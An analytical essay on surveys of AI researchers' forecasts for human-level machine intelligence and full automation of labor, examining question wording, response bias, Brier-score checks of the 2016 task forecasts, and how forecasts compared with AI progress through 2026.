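The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor is much larger. The 2023 aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task (HLMI) by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation (full automation of labor) until 2116.

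An occupation is roughly a set of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including the tasks that make up surgery, teaching and plumbing, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. Full automation could come before HLMI, since some tasks belong to no job, but it should not come long after HLMI. AI Impacts made a stronger claim in 2016, that HLMI logically could not come before full automation. Grace and colleagues later wrote more cautiously that HLMI seems either to imply full automation or to suggest that it is close.

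The groups' unprocessed answers from 2016 were far apart. The median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, while the median for full automation was 0.01%. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away for HLMI and 90 years away for full automation. AI research is a single occupation, but its median was 50 years, ten years longer than the median for HLMI, which covers every task.

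Different people answered the two main questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the occupations group's own answers also show signs of inconsistency. Before the question on full automation, its members had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Their median estimate for a 50% chance of automating that occupation was 100 years, but their median for all occupations, including that one, was 90 years.

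Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents to the other question may have allowed for wars or collapses that would delay automation.

This could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 analysis, the aggregate chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while the chance of full automation doesn't reach 20% until 2051. If respondents regarded the two as the same event and thought a major disruption to science would prevent it altogether, they would need to put the chance of such a disruption before 2047 at about 60% to get from 50% down to 20%. Few AI researchers are likely to think the chance is that high.

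Another possibility is that concrete examples make people more cautious. Respondents in the occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they had chosen as especially hard to automate. By the time they were asked about full automation, they had spent several minutes thinking about what machines can't do. The late dates they gave for AI researchers fit this explanation, because their forecasts had already shifted before they were asked about all jobs at once.

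People may also interpret the words differently. When AI Impacts tested the questions, it got the impression that some people might picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or might predict when employers will adopt the machines, despite being told to consider only feasibility. If so, the two groups were forecasting different things, and both dates could be reasonable.

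An experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations, for example by adding the assumption about disruption to the occupations question, or by asking about HLMI after the four jobs. AI Impacts has instead kept its questions almost identical from one survey to the next. This makes the results comparable across years, but the cause of the gap is still unknown.

### Why averaging the versions does not settle the date

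Randomly assigning experts to different wordings can show that wording changes their answers, but not which answers are more accurate. That depends on when the events happen, and so far outcomes are known only for some of the narrow tasks.

AI Impacts gives equal weight to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions. For HLMI in 2023, this combined estimates of 17 and 34 years into one of 24. The combined date would be seven years too late if 17 is correct and ten years too early if 34 is, but either error is smaller than the one from relying on the wrong version alone. Combining the versions does not correct an error that both share. It also makes the headline date depend on which versions the survey includes, as a third wording would shift the result.

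AI Impacts reports the results for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation separately instead of combining them. Adamczewski argues that this lets people pick the number they like, and he found that the HLMI results had been reported far more widely. When he combined the two, he got a 50% chance by 2073. The public has therefore mostly heard 2047, the HLMI date, though the same survey could equally support 2073 or the full automation date of 2116.

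Part of that change comes from Adamczewski taking the median of people's curves in each year instead of the mean. A few people who expect automation very soon can raise the mean a lot in the early years, and a few who think it may never happen can hold it down later. In his rerun, the mean curve for full automation does not reach 80% until 2843. He has little confidence that the median is better, and chose it largely for convenience.

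The gamma curve is a smaller problem. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a person's points but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through every point, and the aggregate barely changed.

He would rather not report a single year. In his combined analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of experts' answers for 2048 range from 1% to 60%, so the experts disagree a great deal even before anyone chooses how to average their answers.

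Comparisons over time are more reliable because the wording stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with the combined figure of 37 years in 2022. Experts had therefore come to expect HLMI sooner, whichever version of the question better reflects their views.

Other forecasting projects have the same difficulty. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than the other graduates' answers, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"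 survey*, objects to a question that has respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. When a question offers a fixed set of scenarios, people who expect something else have to pick the nearest one.

### Who answers, and whether the answers make sense

Critics have also questioned who takes the survey. Grace wrote the FAQ in October 2025 to answer them, mainly using the 2023 survey. She compares its 15% response rate with an analysis of 199 surveys, where the median was 26% but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. The 15% rate is therefore ordinary, but the results could still be biased if the people who didn't respond think differently.

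AI Impacts compared 369 people who responded to its survey with 589 who did not, using public information about them. The invitation had described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Most such traits had little connection with people's forecasts. Region was the main exception for forecast dates. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest. Correcting for this would move the aggregate date slightly earlier.

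Grace accepts that researchers who work on the dangers of AI are probably more likely to take part. Her rough upper limit on their share is the 10.3% of respondents who said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had been certain of HLMI by 2047, removing them would only lower the aggregate chance of HLMI by then from 50% to about 44%.

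Her best argument against selection is that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median chance of human extinction, 5%, as respondents overall. But this argument, like much of the FAQ, is about the risk from AI, and people who agree on the risk could still disagree about when HLMI will arrive. On dates, the survey's evidence against selection is the comparison of traits and the finding that only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

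Some critics thought that many respondents had skipped questions or given up. Grace replies that AI Impacts showed most questions to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who began answering finished the survey.

The complaint that experts' answers are incoherent is harder to dismiss, and Grace lists it first among the survey's weaknesses. She says their predictions are often inconsistent across different wordings of a question and differ so widely from one another that most individuals must be fairly inaccurate, although the group's combined judgment might still be good. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

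In 2023, 206 people gave at least one impossible set of probabilities, in which an event became less likely as the time allowed for it grew, such as a higher chance within 10 years than within 20. According to Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts discarded these answers, 555 out of 17,793, or about 3%. It also discarded 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

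Both errors suggest that some respondents gave a separate chance for each period instead of a running total. AI Impacts' checks would not catch everyone who did this. Suppose a researcher thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first 10 years, 20% in the next 10 and 30% in the 20 after that. Her answers should be 10%, 30% and 60%. If she misreads the question and writes 10%, 20% and 30%, her answers still rise over time and don't add up to 100%, so they stay in the data, and she seems to expect the event much later than she does. Mistakes like this could account for part of the fixed-years effect, in which case the fixed-probabilities dates would be closer to what researchers believe.

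## Forecasts checked against what happened

The predicted dates for some of ESPAI's forecasts have already passed. In 2016 the median respondent expected many of the survey's 32 narrow tasks to become feasible within a few years. Patrick Levermore, of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored these forecasts in a post that AI Impacts published in March 2023.

The survey counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. Outsiders can't observe that, so Levermore looked for public achievements. He made his judgments in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. If AI had publicly done a task by then, he assumed it had been feasible a year earlier, so he compared each outcome with the chance respondents had given of the task being feasible within five and a half years of the survey. He used only the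 fixed-probabilities answers, because the shortest period in the fixed-years version was ten years.

He judged that AI had done ten of the 32 tasks, and was 90% confident that the right number was between 7 and 15. He estimated from the medians that respondents had expected about nine.

### The Brier score

A total can be right even when most of the individual forecasts are wrong, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which penalizes each forecast separately. The penalty is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 10% forecast gets a penalty of 0.81 (0.9 squared) if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast gets 0.25 either way. The Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

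Respondents had given years for only three probabilities, so Levermore rounded down to the last one they had reached. For simple Python code, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, so he scored the forecast at five and a half years as 10%. He rounded the few forecasts below 10% up to 10%. This gives the following penalties:

| Forecast as scored | Tasks | Happened | Total penalty |
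|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a score of 0.21. The score was 0.19 until Levermore changed two verdicts after readers objected. He changed StarCraft II from done to not done, which had no effect because a 50% forecast scores the same either way. The whole increase came from changing "explaining a computer's game moves" from not done to done. Other verdicts are just as debatable. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, he counted writing a good high-school history essay as not done, and reversing that verdict would raise the score to 0.24.

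Levermore concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job", but their score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone would get by giving every task a 50% chance. Someone who expected AI to do nine of the 32 tasks, but had no idea which nine, would give each task a 28% chance and score 0.22. The experts were about right on how many tasks AI would do, but their views on which ones barely improved their score.

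There is some sign that the experts knew which tasks were easier, but it could be luck. Levermore's own test seems more favourable to them, because when he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was much worse, at 0.31. But he shuffled them only once and had an unlucky draw. With his rounding, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did.

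He also asked whether the experts would have scored better if all their dates had been later, or all earlier. The last column below shows his test repeated without the rounding, by drawing straight lines between each task's three median dates and reading off the probability at five and a half years.

| Change to every date | Levermore's score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
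| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

(His summary gives 0.26 for the first row.) Levermore took his results as slight evidence against dates more than 1.5 times longer or shorter than the experts'. Much of the contrast in his column comes from rounding. Thirteen tasks had a 10% date of exactly five years, so even a small delay moves all thirteen past the five-and-a-half-year line. Without rounding, dates 20% later or sooner score the same as the originals to two decimals. The 2023 results are therefore evidence against a large general bias in these short forecasts, but are compatible with a moderate one in either direction.

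### Two errors that cancelled

The experts' total was close to right because they expected too much in some areas and too little in others. On the straight-line reading, they expected AI to have done about five of the eight tasks they gave at least even odds, and it had done four. They expected it to have done about four of the other 24, and it had done six.

AI had not achieved four of the tasks forecast as likely: beating the best StarCraft II players, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning Atari games in twenty minutes, and folding laundry. It had achieved six tasks forecast as unlikely, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concludes that AI progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

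Progress in games may look slow partly because of Levermore's method. The median respondent gave Angry Birds a 90% chance within six years, and the game doesn't seem especially hard for a computer. Labs may have lost interest. The survey asked what labs could do if they tried, but Levermore could count only what someone had done and announced. He acknowledges that he probably undercounted feasible tasks as a result.

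Later surveys cast more doubt on how closely researchers follow progress outside their own area. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across surveys and found that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later calendar dates for 15 of them than respondents had in 2016. In the clearest case, writing simple Python code, the average predicted wait was 2.5 years longer in the 2022 survey than in the 2023 one, so the 2022 respondents' average forecast must have been 2025 or later. Levermore counted the task as done by February 2023, about seven months after they answered.

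### The 2016 tasks in December 2026

In 2016, the median respondent gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. On the straight-line reading, the medians imply that about 18 tasks should be feasible by now. The table covers six tasks whose outcomes are fairly clear or that test the pattern Levermore found. The verdicts are new and informal, and do not come from Levermore or AI Impacts.

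| Task | Even odds by (2016 median) | Evidence | Verdict on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | AI solves much harder problems | Too late by about 25 years |
| Invent and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | AI has solved hundreds of open problems | Too late by about 40 years for proving, less clear for inventing |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | Done by February 2023 | Too late by at least three years |
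| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only the screen | 2021 | Not done by February 2023 | Too early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Not done by February 2023 | Too early |
| Beat the fastest runners in a 5 km street race with a two-legged robot | 2026 | Not done by February 2023 | Open, but too late by less than five years at most |

The judgment about the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, is based on AI's results on harder mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by September 2026 AI was solving 94% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers. In 2016, the median survey respondent thought AI would not have even a 10% chance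 of matching the best Putnam entrants until 2031 or later.

The survey's theorem task requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and to come up with those theorems itself. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. This is strong evidence that AI can prove such theorems, but weaker evidence that it can come up with good ones, because people had already posed the problems. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole task by 2026.

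The forecasts for physical and gaming tasks erred in the opposite direction from the mathematics forecasts, or by much less. By 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of StarCraft II players, but not the champions. The even-odds date for laundry passed before any robot had publicly matched a shop worker. The race forecast came due in mid-2026, and no robot had met its standard by early 2023, so it cannot be wrong in the way the mathematics forecasts were.

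A task that respondents expected in ten years can arrive at most ten years early. Respondents expected only four of the 32 tasks to take longer than that, and their dates for two of the four, the Putnam and top theorems, turned out to be decades too late, at least for proving. In the same version of the survey, the 2016 median wait for HLMI was 40 years, so that forecast could also be decades too late. But HLMI requires AI to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest ones, and AI's success in mathematics doesn't remove the delays in robotics.

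### How badly researchers misjudged mathematics

Researchers did not correct their forecasts for mathematics as AI improved. In Grace and colleagues' data, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the average predicted wait for publishable theorems changed by less than a month. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce such theorems or solve a long-standing open problem.

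The 2024 ESPAI surveyed more than 1,000 researchers that December, and AI Impacts has since posted the results. Todd notes that the researchers' median date for AI solving a long-unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one 21 months after the survey. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

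Another panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), came closer. It regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. A forecaster who gives 60% by 2040 has not treated 2026 as absurd, though helping is an easier standard than solving, and the event seems to have happened well before 2040.

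### Other forecasts that have come due

Levermore wanted to compare forecasts from several kinds of people. Several such comparisons now exist, and in most of them people expected less AI progress than occurred.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 and reviewed the results in 2025. Its participants included subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

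LEAP's experts made a similar mistake at the end of 2025. They expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than they expected. That score is a noisy measure, because GPT-5.2 solved five problems out of only 15.

A group of AI enthusiasts did much better at predicting benchmark results. The research group Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of these people expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the typical ESPAI respondent.

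| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a score of 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
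| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecast of public concern was three times too high. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion.

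These results complicate AI Impacts' argument about selection. People who choose to answer an AI newsletter's survey are the sort of optimists AI Impacts warned about in 2015, yet on this evidence their short-term forecasts were better than those of broader panels. However, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest of the group. The ability to predict next year's benchmark scores may have little to do with being right about human-level AI.

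Todd compiled forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone's were too low. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, followed by AI experts. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it had already reached 40% at the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July.

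He blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its earlier pace. He also added percentage points where he should have multiplied. On a hard benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so early gains look deceptively small.

These misses are related, because scores in mathematics and coding tend to rise together as models improve, and better models also sell better. A forecaster who underestimated the general pace would be too low on all of these measures, so Todd's list is closer to one large error than to half a dozen separate ones. The list also comes from one period of unusually fast progress. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

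Some forecasts were too early. Todd found that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. The most detailed example is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded its first predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026. They estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so changes due in eight months took about a year. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. But its forecast of OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was slightly too low, at $18 billion compared with about $20 billion.

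AI 2027 was one of the most aggressive forecasts. It described the course its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median date. The forecast was too fast by a quarter or a third, which shows that people could still overestimate AI in this period, but only by expecting much more than the typical expert did.

### Expert dates for AGI in 2026

Despite these surprises, not all experts expect human-level AI very soon. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that all five groups of forecasters it covered had moved their dates earlier in recent years. But in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median date of 2050 for AGI among LEAP's experts.

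The 2050 date is only a year earlier than 2051, the median that AI Impacts found in 2015 for AI researchers outside AGI, and 17 years later than the 2033 median for AGI researchers. Most of those older predictions date from 2011 and 2012, when 2051 was about 40 years away. In 2026, 2050 is 24 years away, so the wait has shrunk by about two fifths although the date has hardly changed.

The match is partly a coincidence, because the questions and the people differ. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, who may expect AGI later than AI researchers do. Its definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, which should make its dates earlier than those for HLMI. LEAP also asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could take years. The panel answered in April and May 2026, about four months before AI apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem.
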